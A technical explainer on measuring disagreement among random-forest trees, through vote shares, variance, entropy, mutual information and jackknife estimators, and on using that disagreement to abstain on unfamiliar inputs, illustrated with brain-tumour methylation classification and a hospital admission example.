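# Disagreement between the trees of a random forest as a signal to abstain or defer on unfamiliar inputs

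## Random forests, unfamiliar inputs and the option not to answer

A random forest is a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, often several hundred. Each tree learns from a slightly different version of the training data, so the trees disagree more about some inputs than others. A system can treat strong disagreement as a warning and decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

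Brain-tumour diagnosis shows why such a warning would be useful. A random forest from Heidelberg sorts tumours by their DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA that partly reflects the kind of cell the tumour grew from. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*, a review from December 2025, describes it as the most widely used algorithm for this task. A laboratory uploads a methylation profile and receives a score for each class in the model, and the scores add up to 1. In *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018) show one sample that fitted none of the classes, probably a carcinoma metastasis, which is a cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Even for such a sample, some class has the highest score, and a system that simply reports the top class will give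 it as the answer.

The Heidelberg pathologists use a stricter rule. They accept a class at a score of 0.9 or more. They would probably also accept a score down to 0.84 if the sample contained plenty of tumour cells and there was no strong evidence against the class. For scores between 0.5 and 0.84, they look for further evidence, such as the sequence of a particular gene, and they generally discard scores below 0.5. The scores are probability estimates that a second statistical model calculates from the forest's output, rather than raw vote counts.

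*Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Heidelberg platform had analysed over 160,000 profiles by October 2024. A considerable number fitted none of the 91 classes in the version of the classifier then in use, and some of these turned out to be tumour types that nobody had yet defined. The new version has 184 subclasses, partly because it adds such types and partly because it divides known types more finely. A confident wrong answer could affect treatment, because a lower grade can be a reason for less intensive therapy. Of 96 childhood tumours that pathologists had first reported as high-grade gliomas, the new classifier placed 22% in a lower-grade subclass with a score of at least 0.9.

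### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree is a sequence of simple tests. For example, a hospital might use one to predict from a few measurements whether an emergency patient will need admission. A patient aged 72 arrives with a heart rate of 88. The first test, at the root of the tree, is whether the patient is over 60. This patient is, so the next test is whether the heart rate is above 100. It isn't, and that branch ends in a leaf. The hospital had admitted 30 of the 40 training patients who reached this leaf, so the tree predicts admission with a probability of 0.75. The training algorithm chose each test by finding the feature and cut-off that best separated admitted patients from the rest.

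Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, describe the same thing geometrically. The leaves divide the space of all possible inputs into rectangular boxes, so every input, however strange, falls into a box and receives that box's prediction. Shaker and Hüllermeier also add one imaginary training case per class to each leaf before computing its probabilities. This barely changes the probability in the leaf above, which becomes 31/42, or 0.74, but a leaf with a single admitted patient gives 0.67 instead of 1.

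A deterministic algorithm run 300 times on the same data would grow 300 identical trees, so a forest needs some source of variety. One source is bagging, which trains each tree on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. With 1,000 patients, each tree's sample consists of 1,000 draws. Some patients appear several times, and the chance that a given patient does not appear at all is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. A small change in the sample can alter a test near the root, which may change every test below it.

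The trees also differ because of feature subsampling, which limits each tree, or each split in a tree, to a random subset of the input features. If age is by far the best predictor of admission, nearly every bagged tree will split on age first. Feature subsampling forces some of them to start with another feature, such as heart rate.

Ho (1995), in *Random Decision Forests*, grew each tree on a random subset of the features. Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, tested trees that pick each split at random from the 20 best candidates. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined bagging with a new random choice of features at every split, which is what most people now mean by "random forest".

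Bagging and feature subsampling create variety in different ways, which affects what disagreement between trees can mean. Dietterich pointed out that bagging loses its effect on very large training sets, because every resample contains enough examples to produce much the same tree. Random choices inside the tree-growing algorithm still produce different trees, even with unlimited data. Ho noted that a tree's predictions cannot depend on a feature the tree never received. An unfamiliar input can therefore make trees disagree. For example, if a new input is unusual only in its heart rate, trees without that feature will treat it as an ordinary case, while trees that use it may make a different prediction.

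Variety among the trees also makes the forest more accurate. Breiman proved that a forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s². The strength of the trees, s, is the average margin by which the share of trees voting for the correct class exceeds the share voting for the most popular wrong class. In a two-class problem, ρ is the average correlation between one tree being right and another being right on the same inputs. If the trees are right 80% of the time on average, s is 0.6, and the bound is about 36% for ρ = 0.2 and about 18% for ρ = 0.1. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, and it is mainly useful for showing that, for equally strong trees, the maximum possible error of the forest falls as the trees' errors coincide less. In one of Breiman's tests, on recognising letters, the individual trees had an error rate of about 20% and the forest had one of 3.5%.

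There are two usual ways to combine the trees. In Breiman's version, each tree votes for one class, and the class with the largest vote share (the fraction of trees that vote for it) wins. Ho instead averaged the class fractions in the leaves. The two methods can give different results. If three trees put the probability of admission at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, admission wins the vote two to one, but the average is only 0.40, so averaging predicts that the patient will go home. Ho's trees kept splitting until almost every leaf held a single class, and for such trees the two methods give nearly the same results.

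In bagging, each resample leaves out about a third of the training examples, so every example has a group of trees that did not train on it. Combining only those trees gives an out-of-bag prediction for the example, which works like a test on new data without setting any data aside. In a forest of 300 trees, roughly 110 take part in each out-of-bag prediction. Using fewer trees makes the estimated error slightly too high unless the forest is large enough for extra trees to make no difference. Out-of-bag predictions also show how much the trees normally disagree about familiar inputs, but not about unfamiliar ones, because every out-of-bag example comes from the training data.

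### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The term covers several situations, and a method that detects one may miss another.

The simplest kind of unfamiliar input has a value outside the training range. For a hospital model trained only on adults, a six-year-old's age is such a value. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. The system uses a separate outlier detector to identify these patients.

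An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar values in a new way. The training data might include many patients over 80 and many with a heart rate above 150, but nobody with both. Checking each feature separately would not flag such a patient as unfamiliar.

A new class is a different problem because the correct answer is missing from the model's list. The previous version of the Heidelberg classifier had no class for DGONC, a rare tumour type included in the new version, so any tumour type it reported for a DGONC sample had to be wrong. The measurements of a new class may look unusual or much like those of a class the model already has.

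The last kind is a change that does not appear in the measured features. Suppose more and more of the hospital's patients take a drug that slows the heart, and the model has no feature for medication. A seriously ill patient on the drug may have the same recorded age and heart rate as a healthy patient in the training data. Both follow the same path through every tree, so no score computed from the forest's output can distinguish them, however many trees it has. To detect the change, the hospital would have to record the medication or notice from later outcomes that the predictions had stopped working.

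### Noisy outcomes and missing knowledge

A model can also be unsure about familiar inputs. Shaker and Hüllermeier distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip. Someone who has watched a fair coin land ten thousand times still can't predict the next toss. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

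A forest's averaged probability doesn't show whether an outcome is a toss-up or the forest lacks relevant data. Suppose 100 trees together give a patient a 50% probability of admission. All 100 may have reached leaves in which half the past patients went home, so each tree gives a probability of 50%. Or 50 trees may give a probability of 100% and the other 50 a probability of 0%. The average is the same in both cases, but the trees disagree only in the second. A disagreement score is any number that grows as the trees' predictions for one input differ more. It is meant to identify cases like the second, where the forest may lack relevant data.

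Ruggieri and Pugnana similarly distinguish ambiguity rejection, which withholds an answer on inputs near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which does so on inputs far from the training data. For example, a further medical test might resolve an ambiguous patient's case, whereas a run of novel patients suggests that the model needs new training data.

A low score on the Heidelberg platform does not by itself reveal a new disease. Sill and colleagues took 97,213 tumours that the new version scored at 0.7 or higher. The old version had scored only 79,749 of them that high. Some of the remaining 17,464 belonged to newly defined subclasses, but roughly a quarter were glioblastomas and astrocytomas of well-established types, which the new version could identify more confidently after training on more data. The comparison is biased towards the new version, since it includes only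 tumours that the new version scored well, some of them from its own training set, but it still shows that low scores had more than one cause.

### Measuring the decision not to answer

Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a system that can withhold answers as having two parts, a predictor and a selection function that determines whether to release each prediction. The selection function usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. It can instead use a disagreement score, withholding the prediction when the score is too high.

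The examples in this table come from one imaginary test with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Return no prediction | The system gives no answer for 200 of the 1,000 inputs |
| Defer | Abstain and pass the case to a person or another system | A doctor receives 150 of those 200 cases |
| Coverage | The fraction of inputs that the system answers | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
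| Selective risk | The error rate on the inputs that the system answers | 24 of the 800 answers are wrong, or 3% |
| AUROC | The chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing | The unfamiliar input scores higher in 91% of random pairs, so the AUROC is 0.91 |
| FPR at 95% | The false-alarm rate at the threshold that gets 95% of the target class right | A threshold that flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs also flags 180 of the 900 familiar ones, or 20% |

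Coverage and selective risk have to be read together, because a system that answers one easy question and abstains on everything else will rarely make a mistake but would be of little use. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* reports that the new Heidelberg classifier gave 135 of 163 childhood tumours a score of at least 0.9 at the level of tumour families. A system that answered only when this score reached 0.9 would have a coverage of 82.8%. The count leaves out 19 further samples that the classifier labelled as control tissue, so the figure depends on whether such a label counts as an answer.

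The false-positive rate (FPR) at 95% needs care because the target class varies between studies. In the table, the target is the unfamiliar inputs. Other studies use the familiar inputs as the target. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. In the imaginary test, a threshold that lets through 855 of the 900 familiar inputs might also let through 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. The same disagreement score would then have an FPR at 95% of 20% under the first definition and 40% under the second.

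A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low selective risk. The forest may be right about some unfamiliar inputs, and it will be wrong about some familiar ones where the outcome is noisy. A score could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still not catch the errors on familiar ones. Data sets don't record how uncertain a model should have been, so Shaker and Hüllermeier instead test whether their scores are useful for abstaining. They let the forest abstain on a growing share of inputs, starting with the most uncertain, and check whether accuracy on the rest rises. If the forest abstained at random, accuracy would stay flat.

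The central question is whether disagreement between trees identifies the inputs that a system should not answer, and for which of the four kinds of unfamiliar input. A further question is whether the same holds for neural networks. The networks in a deep ensemble train on the same data and differ in their random starting weights, so they have no equivalent of bagging or feature subsampling to make them more varied. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they may agree on a wrong answer and so give no warning of the error.

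## Computing a disagreement score from the trees

To score a new input, a program sends it down every tree and records the leaf it reaches in each one. A forest of 300 trees gives 300 leaves, each with its own training cases and prediction. A disagreement score reduces the 300 predictions to a single number. The formula depends on whether the trees output votes, quantities or class probabilities.

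### Votes

With votes, the program only has to count. If 240 of 300 trees vote to admit a patient, the vote share for admission, v, is 0.8. In a problem with two classes, the mutual agreement rate is

A = 2|v − 0.5|

which comes to 0.6 for this patient. A is 1 when all the trees vote the same way and 0 when they split evenly, regardless of which class wins. Since A falls as the trees disagree more, the disagreement score is 1 − A. The term "mutual agreement" appears in work on malware detectors by Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*. Their later paper, *When a Tree Falls* (2017), treats a prediction as unreliable when enough of the votes disagree.

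When there are two classes, other formulas for scoring the votes add little. For example, the variance of the votes is v(1 − v) = (1 − A²)/4, which rises whenever A falls, so a system that abstains on the 10% most disputed inputs will pick the same inputs with either formula. The number of trees matters more, because A can take only six values with 10 trees, and many inputs will tie, while it can take 151 values with 300 trees.

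### Quantities

A forest can also predict a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. The usual disagreement score is then the variance of the trees' predictions:

V = (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)²

Here M is the number of trees, f_m is the prediction of tree m, and f̄ is the average prediction. If four trees predict 2, 3, 3 and 4 days, the average is 3 and the variance is 0.5. If they predict 1, 1, 5 and 5 days, the average is still 3 but the variance is 4. The square root of the variance is in days, about 0.7 in the first case and 2 in the second.

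The variance between trees leaves out the variation among patients within a leaf. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the standard way to combine the two, in which an ensemble's total variance is the variance between its members' predictions plus the average variance within them. Suppose all four trees send a patient to leaves where half the past patients stayed for 1 day and half for 5. Every tree predicts 3 days, so the variance between trees is 0, the variance within leaves is 4, and the total is 4. If the trees instead predict 1, 1, 5 and 5 days from leaves with no variation, the variance between trees is 4 and the variance within leaves is 0, so the total is still 4.

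The variance measures only how much the trees differ from one another, so it can be low when they are all wrong. If every tree predicts 3 days for a patient who will stay for 8, V is 0. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods of estimating uncertainty in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They used 13 data sets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, and the simulation let them calculate how uncertain each method should have been. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible answers better than they tracked the full expected error, because they missed the model's own bias.

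### Class probabilities

When trees output class probabilities, a program can separate disagreement between the trees from doubt within each tree. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the classes y, and the result is in bits. With two classes, the entropy is 1 bit when one class has a probability of 50%, 0.286 bits at 95% and 0 at 100%.

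The Laplace correction is the standard name for the imaginary cases, one per class, that Shaker and Hüllermeier add to each leaf. If a leaf holds n training cases, of which n_y belong to class y, and there are K classes, the tree gives class y a probability of (n_y + 1)/(n + K). The forest's scores then take three steps:

1. Average the trees' probabilities and take the entropy of the result. This is the total entropy.
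2. Take the entropy of each tree's own probabilities and average these entropies. This is the average member uncertainty.
3. Subtract the average member uncertainty from the total entropy. The difference is the mutual information.

The mutual information is the disagreement score. It is zero if all the trees give the same probabilities and grows as these diverge. Shaker and Hüllermeier use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, and use the average uncertainty of the individual trees to measure aleatoric uncertainty. They reason that a single tree involves no doubt about which model is right, so any uncertainty in its prediction must concern the outcome.

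The following table shows the three scores for three patients, in bits.

| Patient | Trees' probabilities of admission | Total entropy | Average member uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disputed | Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Clear | All 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

The total entropy depends only on the forest's average prediction, so it doesn't separate the toss-up patient from the disputed one. The mutual information does, but it is zero for both the toss-up patient and the clear one. A system that abstained only when the mutual information was high would answer for patients like the toss-up one and be wrong about half the time.

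The vote share can't separate noise from a lack of knowledge either, because counting votes discards the trees' probabilities. Suppose half the trees give the toss-up patient a probability of 0.51 and the other half 0.49. The vote splits evenly, as it does for the disputed patient, although the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits. If instead every tree gives a probability of 0.51, the vote is unanimous and A is 1, as it is for the clear patient.

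Entropy also handles more than two classes. Suppose the most popular tumour class gets half the votes. The other half might all go to one closely related class, or they might be spread evenly over 50 others. The top class's vote share is 0.5 either way, but the entropy of the votes is 1 bit in the first case and 3.8 bits in the second. The maximum entropy for K classes is log₂ K, or about 6.5 bits for the 91 classes of the older Heidelberg classifier and 7.5 bits for the 184 subclasses of the new one. A laboratory that adds classes therefore can't simply keep the same threshold in bits.

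Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to reading these scores as amounts of noise and ignorance. One of their examples is a model that assigns equal plausibility to every probability from 0 to 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing. A forest would resemble it if its trees' probabilities were spread evenly over that range. Its mutual information would be about 0.28 bits, whereas a forest with half its trees at 0 and half at 1 would score 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues argue that complete ignorance should get the highest score. The ordering is reasonable for a measure of disagreement, since trees at opposite extremes differ more, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much the forest has left to learn.

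Their objection to the average member uncertainty matters more for unfamiliar inputs, because the score is an estimate of noise from the same model whose predictions are in doubt. When a forest trained on adults makes a prediction for a six-year-old, every leaf it uses contains only adults. The mix of outcomes among those adults is poor evidence of how unpredictable the child's outcome is.

### Fully grown trees

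The distinction between noise and disagreement no longer holds if the trees are fully grown, meaning that they keep splitting until each leaf contains a single class. Suppose each patient in some familiar group has a 50% chance of being admitted to the hospital. A shallow tree might put 20 of them in one leaf, 10 of whom were admitted, and give a probability of 0.5. A fully grown tree keeps dividing the group until each leaf has only admitted patients or only patients who went home, so without smoothing its probability is always 1 or 0.

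Different trees divide the group in different ways, so for a new patient in the group, about half the trees may predict 1 and half 0. Each tree's entropy is zero, so the average member uncertainty is zero and the mutual information equals the total entropy of 1 bit. The outcome is as random as before, but all the uncertainty is now counted as disagreement.

The Laplace correction prevents the zeros but introduces a different problem. In a leaf with a single training case, it gives that case's class a probability of 2/3, which makes the entropy 0.918 bits. If every leaf holds one case, the average member uncertainty is 0.918 bits for every input. The mutual information then depends only on the vote share and ranks inputs in the same order as 1 − A, but on a much smaller scale.

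Other corrections put the score on different scales. *Random Forests for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Estimation of Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2019) applies its correction only to classes missing from a leaf. In a leaf with n cases, each missing class gets a probability of 1/(κn), where κ is a constant, and the program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The table compares the methods for single-case leaves and an evenly split vote, with κ set to 3 for illustration.

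| Correction | Each tree's probability | Average member uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing classes only, κ = 3 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Laplace | 0.667 or 0.333 | 0.918 | 0.082 |

The trees and their votes are identical in all three rows. A system that abstained above 0.1 bits would abstain on this input under the first two methods, but under the Laplace correction it would never abstain on any input. The effect is stronger with more classes. With 184 classes, a leaf containing one case gives that case's class a probability of 2/185, or 1.1%, and every other class 0.5%, which almost erases the tree's vote.

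Larger leaves reduce the problem because the real cases outweigh the imaginary ones. But even a large leaf can give false certainty, because the training algorithm chooses splits that separate the classes in the training data, which can make the leaf look purer than it would on new data. *Random Forests for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Estimation* therefore uses "honest" trees, which use one part of the data to choose splits and another to calculate the leaf probabilities.

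### Using the number of cases in a leaf

A leaf where the hospital admitted 5 of 10 patients and a leaf where it admitted 50 of 100 both give a probability of 0.5. The entropy scores treat them alike, although the larger leaf is much better evidence that the true probability is near 0.5. Shaker and Hüllermeier's second method, based on relative likelihood, accounts for this difference.

For a leaf where a patients were admitted and b went home, the method considers every possible true admission rate θ. The plausibility of θ is θ^a(1 − θ)^b, divided by the value of the same expression at the best-fitting rate, a/(a + b). For each θ, the method takes the smaller of the plausibility and 2θ − 1. The largest of these values is the support for admission, which is therefore high only when some highly plausible θ clearly favours admission. The support for going home is calculated the same way, with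 1 − 2θ in place of 2θ − 1. The epistemic score is the smaller of the two supports, and the aleatoric score is 1 minus the larger. The forest's scores are the averages over its trees.

The leaf with 5 of 10 patients admitted has an epistemic score of 0.41 and an aleatoric score of 0.59. With 50 of 100 admitted, the scores are 0.18 and 0.82. A leaf with only one patient, who was admitted, has an epistemic score of 0.33. With ten patients, all admitted, the epistemic score falls to 0.001. The method does not measure disagreement between trees. If every tree sends an input to a leaf with only one admitted patient, the trees agree completely and the mutual information is zero, but the epistemic score is still 0.33.

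Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, tried another alternative, which lets each tree's initial weight vary from half to twice an equal share. With two classes, their disagreement score is the width of the range of averages that these weights can produce. If all the trees fit the training data equally well, the disputed patient's average can range from 0.275 to 0.725, which gives a score of 0.45. The toss-up and clear patients both score zero. In tests with forests of 10 trees, this score seemed to work better than mutual information for choosing when to abstain.

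### Choosing a score for the task

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) tested the entropy and relative-likelihood scores on public data sets, including one on diabetes. They trained forests of 50 trees, each at most 10 levels deep, on 70% of the data. On the other 30%, average accuracy over 100 repetitions rose steadily as the forest abstained more often. This held for every score, including the aleatoric and epistemic ones, and they found no systematic difference between the two methods. Small neural networks that randomly dropped some of their connections gave similar results.

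All the test cases came from the same data sets as the training cases, so the experiment contained no unfamiliar inputs. It showed that the scores could be used to find likely errors on familiar data, where a noisy outcome is as good a reason to abstain as a lack of knowledge.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found clearer differences and argue that the best score depends on the task. They prove that a system that can abstain should answer the inputs with the lowest expected error first. The forest's estimate of its chance of error is 1 minus the highest averaged class probability, a form of total uncertainty that doesn't require measuring disagreement. They tested forests of 20 trees on two data sets, one about forest vegetation and one about poker hands. The table gives the error rate on the answered inputs, averaged over all levels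 of abstention, so lower is better.

| Score used for abstaining | Vegetation | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − highest averaged probability | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Total entropy | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Average member uncertainty | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Mutual information | 0.276 | 0.224 |

Mutual information did worse than both forms of total uncertainty on both data sets, presumably because it gives low scores to inputs for which the trees agree that the classes are about equally likely. With two classes, the top two rows would be identical, since total entropy and 1 minus the highest probability would rank inputs in the same order.

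Hofman and colleagues recommend mutual information for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their evidence comes from neural networks that classify images. With deep ensembles of five networks, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 on three collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for a score that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. That cruder score did best at choosing which unlabelled examples a person should label next. The image experiments compared disagreement scores only with one another, so they don't show that mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs better than total entropy does.

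Haas and Hüllermeier made that comparison using ensembles of 10 gradient-boosted models, each a sequence of trees in which every new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The unfamiliar inputs came from an unrelated data set about songs. For models trained on white wines, six versions of the disagreement score had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for total uncertainty. For models trained on breast-cancer cases, the AUROCs were only 0.34 to 0.52 for disagreement, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for average member uncertainty. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar inputs tended to cause less disagreement than the familiar ones.

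These figures may not carry over to random forests, whose members are single trees. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) compared random forests with ensembles of boosted models and found that the boosted ensembles were usually better at detecting errors and, especially, unfamiliar inputs.

Theory also gives a reason to expect mixed results. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the score that catches the most unfamiliar inputs at any given false-alarm rate is a likelihood ratio, which is how common an input is among unfamiliar inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones. A forest's disagreement score estimates neither quantity, so it does well only where it happens to rank inputs in a similar order to the ratio. The ratio's order changes with the kind of unfamiliar input, so a disagreement score that works for songs among wines may fail for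 children among adults.

The Python package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) works with scikit-learn, the library Shaker and Hüllermeier used for their forests. Its benchmark follows Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier's proposal to use total uncertainty for abstaining and epistemic uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In its tests on image classifiers, a single network was highly competitive at abstaining, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images very different from the training data. In a forest, both scores come from the same leaf probabilities, so a system can calculate total entropy and mutual information together and set a separate threshold for each.

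## What the spread between trees measures, and how the forest's settings change it

A disagreement score measures the spread between the trees of one forest, all grown from the same training set. If the hospital had collected its records in a different year, every tree would have been different, and their predictions might all have shifted in the same direction. The score can't detect a shift that all the trees share.

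### The visible and hidden parts of the variance

Suppose we train many forests of B trees, each with a new training set and new random choices, and use each forest to make a prediction for the same patient. Across these forests, let s² be the variance of a single tree's prediction, and let r be the correlation between the predictions of two trees in the same forest. r differs from Breiman's ρ, which concerns whether trees are right on the same inputs.

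The forest's prediction is the average of its trees, so its variance is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by B². There are B variances of s² and B(B − 1) covariances of rs², which gives

Var(forest) = rs² + (1 − r)s²/B

Adding trees shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

The expected spread comes from comparing two trees. The variance of the difference between them is s² + s² − 2rs², or 2(1 − r)s². The sample variance of a group of trees is, on average, half of this:

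Expected spread = (1 − r)s²

The formula for V in the previous section divides by the number of trees rather than by that number minus one, which makes V 0.3% smaller for 300 trees.

The spread therefore measures the part of the variance that averaging removes, which comes from the forest's own random choices. It does not include rs², the part that stays in the forest's prediction and comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. The table shows both parts for s² = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2 in a single tree's predicted probability.

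| Correlation r | Visible spread, (1 − r)s² | Hidden variance, rs² | Standard deviation of a very large forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.19 |

In the second row the spread is a seventh as large, yet the forest's prediction has three times the variance. The extreme case is r = 1. Suppose every tree would vote for admission under half of all possible training sets and against it under the other half. The hospital has only one training set, so it gets a unanimous vote, even though the opposite vote was equally likely.

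The spread also leaves out any bias that the trees share, because that bias cancels out when one tree's prediction is subtracted from another's. If the true probability of admission is 0.9 and the trees predict 0.6 on average over all the repetitions, the bias adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected squared error, which is more than twice s² in the table.

The spread can still be useful for ranking inputs. If r is about the same for every input, the hidden variance equals the visible spread times a fixed factor, r/(1 − r). This factor is 0.43 for r = 0.3 and 9 for r = 0.9. The inputs with the widest spread then also have the least stable predictions, even though the spread is far too small to serve as an error bar. The ranking fails when r varies between inputs, for example if all the trees rely on the same few training cases for an unfamiliar patient.

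*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves the same formula for a fixed set of training inputs whose outcomes vary, and calls the remaining term the covariance floor. In a simulation with 400 training cases, O'Connell redrew the outcomes 300 times and grew forests of increasing size. Their variance levelled off within 1.3% of the floor, which O'Connell had estimated separately from pairs of 8,000-tree forests.

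O'Connell traces the floor to two causes. First, trees reuse the same training cases. Any given patient appears in both of two bagged samples about 40% of the time, and if that patient's outcome was a fluke, it can mislead both trees. Second, trees often choose similar splits because the same features predict the outcome best. O'Connell argues that similar splits create covariance even between trees grown on separate data. Strictly, trees grown on independent samples have independent chance errors, so the effect of similar splits is better described as a shared bias, but either way the trees agree on the error.

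### Estimating the forest's own variance

The trees contain information about the hidden part that the spread ignores. Because of bagging, some trees train on several copies of a patient's record and others on none. If the trees with more copies tend to predict a higher probability, that record influences the forest. The infinitesimal jackknife, which Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, adapted to forests, adds up these influences:

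V_IJ = Σ C_i², where C_i = (1/B) Σ (N_bi − 1)(t_b − t̄)

Here N_bi is the number of copies of training case i in tree b's sample, t_b is that tree's prediction, and t̄ is the forest's average prediction. The first sum runs over the training cases and the second over the trees. The method needs only a record of which cases each tree received, and no extra trees.

The method does need a large forest. With few trees, each C_i is mostly noise, and squaring that noise makes the estimate too high by about nv̂/B, where n is the number of training cases, v̂ is the spread between the trees and B is the number of trees. For 1,000 patients, 300 trees and a spread of 0.028, the excess is 0.093, nearly eight times the hidden variance of 0.012 that the method is meant to estimate. Wager and colleagues subtract this excess. By their approximation, the corrected estimate in this example would still have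 a standard error of about 0.005 with 300 trees and about 0.002 with 1,000.

The number of trees has to grow in proportion to n^1.5 without the correction, but only in proportion to n with it. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (2026), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, gives the same rates. According to *Empirical Likelihood for Random Forests and Ensembles* (2025), Wager and Athey proved in 2018 that, under certain conditions, the infinitesimal jackknife converges to the right variance as the training set grows.

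A related method, the jackknife-after-bootstrap, compares the whole forest's prediction with that of the trees whose samples left out a given training case. Wager and colleagues found that it needs 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy. It also tends to overestimate the variance, while the infinitesimal jackknife tends to underestimate it. For a bagged regression model of prostate-cancer data, the two methods gave 0.093 and 0.067, and Wager and colleagues considered the average, 0.08, less biased than either.

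Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, change how the forest is built. Each tree trains on a small subsample of k cases, drawn without replacement, where k grows more slowly than the square root of n. For large n, the forest's prediction then approximately follows a normal distribution with variance

(k²/n)c + s²/B

where c is the covariance between two trees whose subsamples have exactly one case in common. The factor k²/n is also the average number of cases that two subsamples share, so the first term plays the role of rs². To estimate c, a program picks one training case, grows many trees on subsamples that include it and averages their predictions. It repeats this for other cases and takes the variance of the averages. Mentch and Hooker usually grew at least 500 trees for each chosen case.

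The resulting interval is for the forest's expected prediction, which may differ from the truth. Mentch and Hooker describe it as a reasonable range for the prediction of a forest rebuilt from new data. A wide interval therefore indicates that the prediction is unstable, though it may still be accurate. In a test on cars' fuel consumption, Wager and colleagues found one prediction that was almost exactly right but had a large standard error of 2 miles per gallon. The vehicle was a Dodge Rampage, a cross between a car and a truck, and they suggest that the forest did not consistently group it with either.

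These estimators are better when someone needs an error bar, for instance to judge whether a predicted probability of 0.55 might have been 0.45 with another year's records. They are also better for comparing the stability of forests with different settings, since a change in settings can move the visible and hidden parts in opposite directions. For ranking inputs within one forest, the plain spread takes less computation and works well if r is fairly constant. Software may offer several of these measures. The R package *mlr3mbo* (2026), for example, presents three different quantities as the forest's uncertainty: the jackknife-after-bootstrap, the variance between trees, and that variance plus the average variance within leaves.

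None of these methods measures the bias that the trees share. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) uses actual errors, which include both bias and noise. The errors are the out-of-bag errors of the training cases that most often share a leaf with the new input. Across 35 regression data sets, about 200 such neighbours were generally enough for intervals to contain the true value as often as intended. The method assumes that new inputs behave like the training data, so this coverage isn't assured for an unfamiliar input.

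### Comparing whole forests

Comparing the averages of several forests doesn't reveal the hidden part if the forests share a training set and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Their averages then differ only because each forest has a limited number of trees, so the variance between them is (1 − r)s²/B. If each forest had its own training set, the variance would be rs² + (1 − r)s²/B. The table compares the two designs for s² = 0.04 and r = 0.3.

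| Trees per forest | Variance between forests: same data, different seeds | Variance between forests: new training set for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0280 | 0.0400 |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0148 |
| 64 | 0.0004 | 0.0124 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.0121 |

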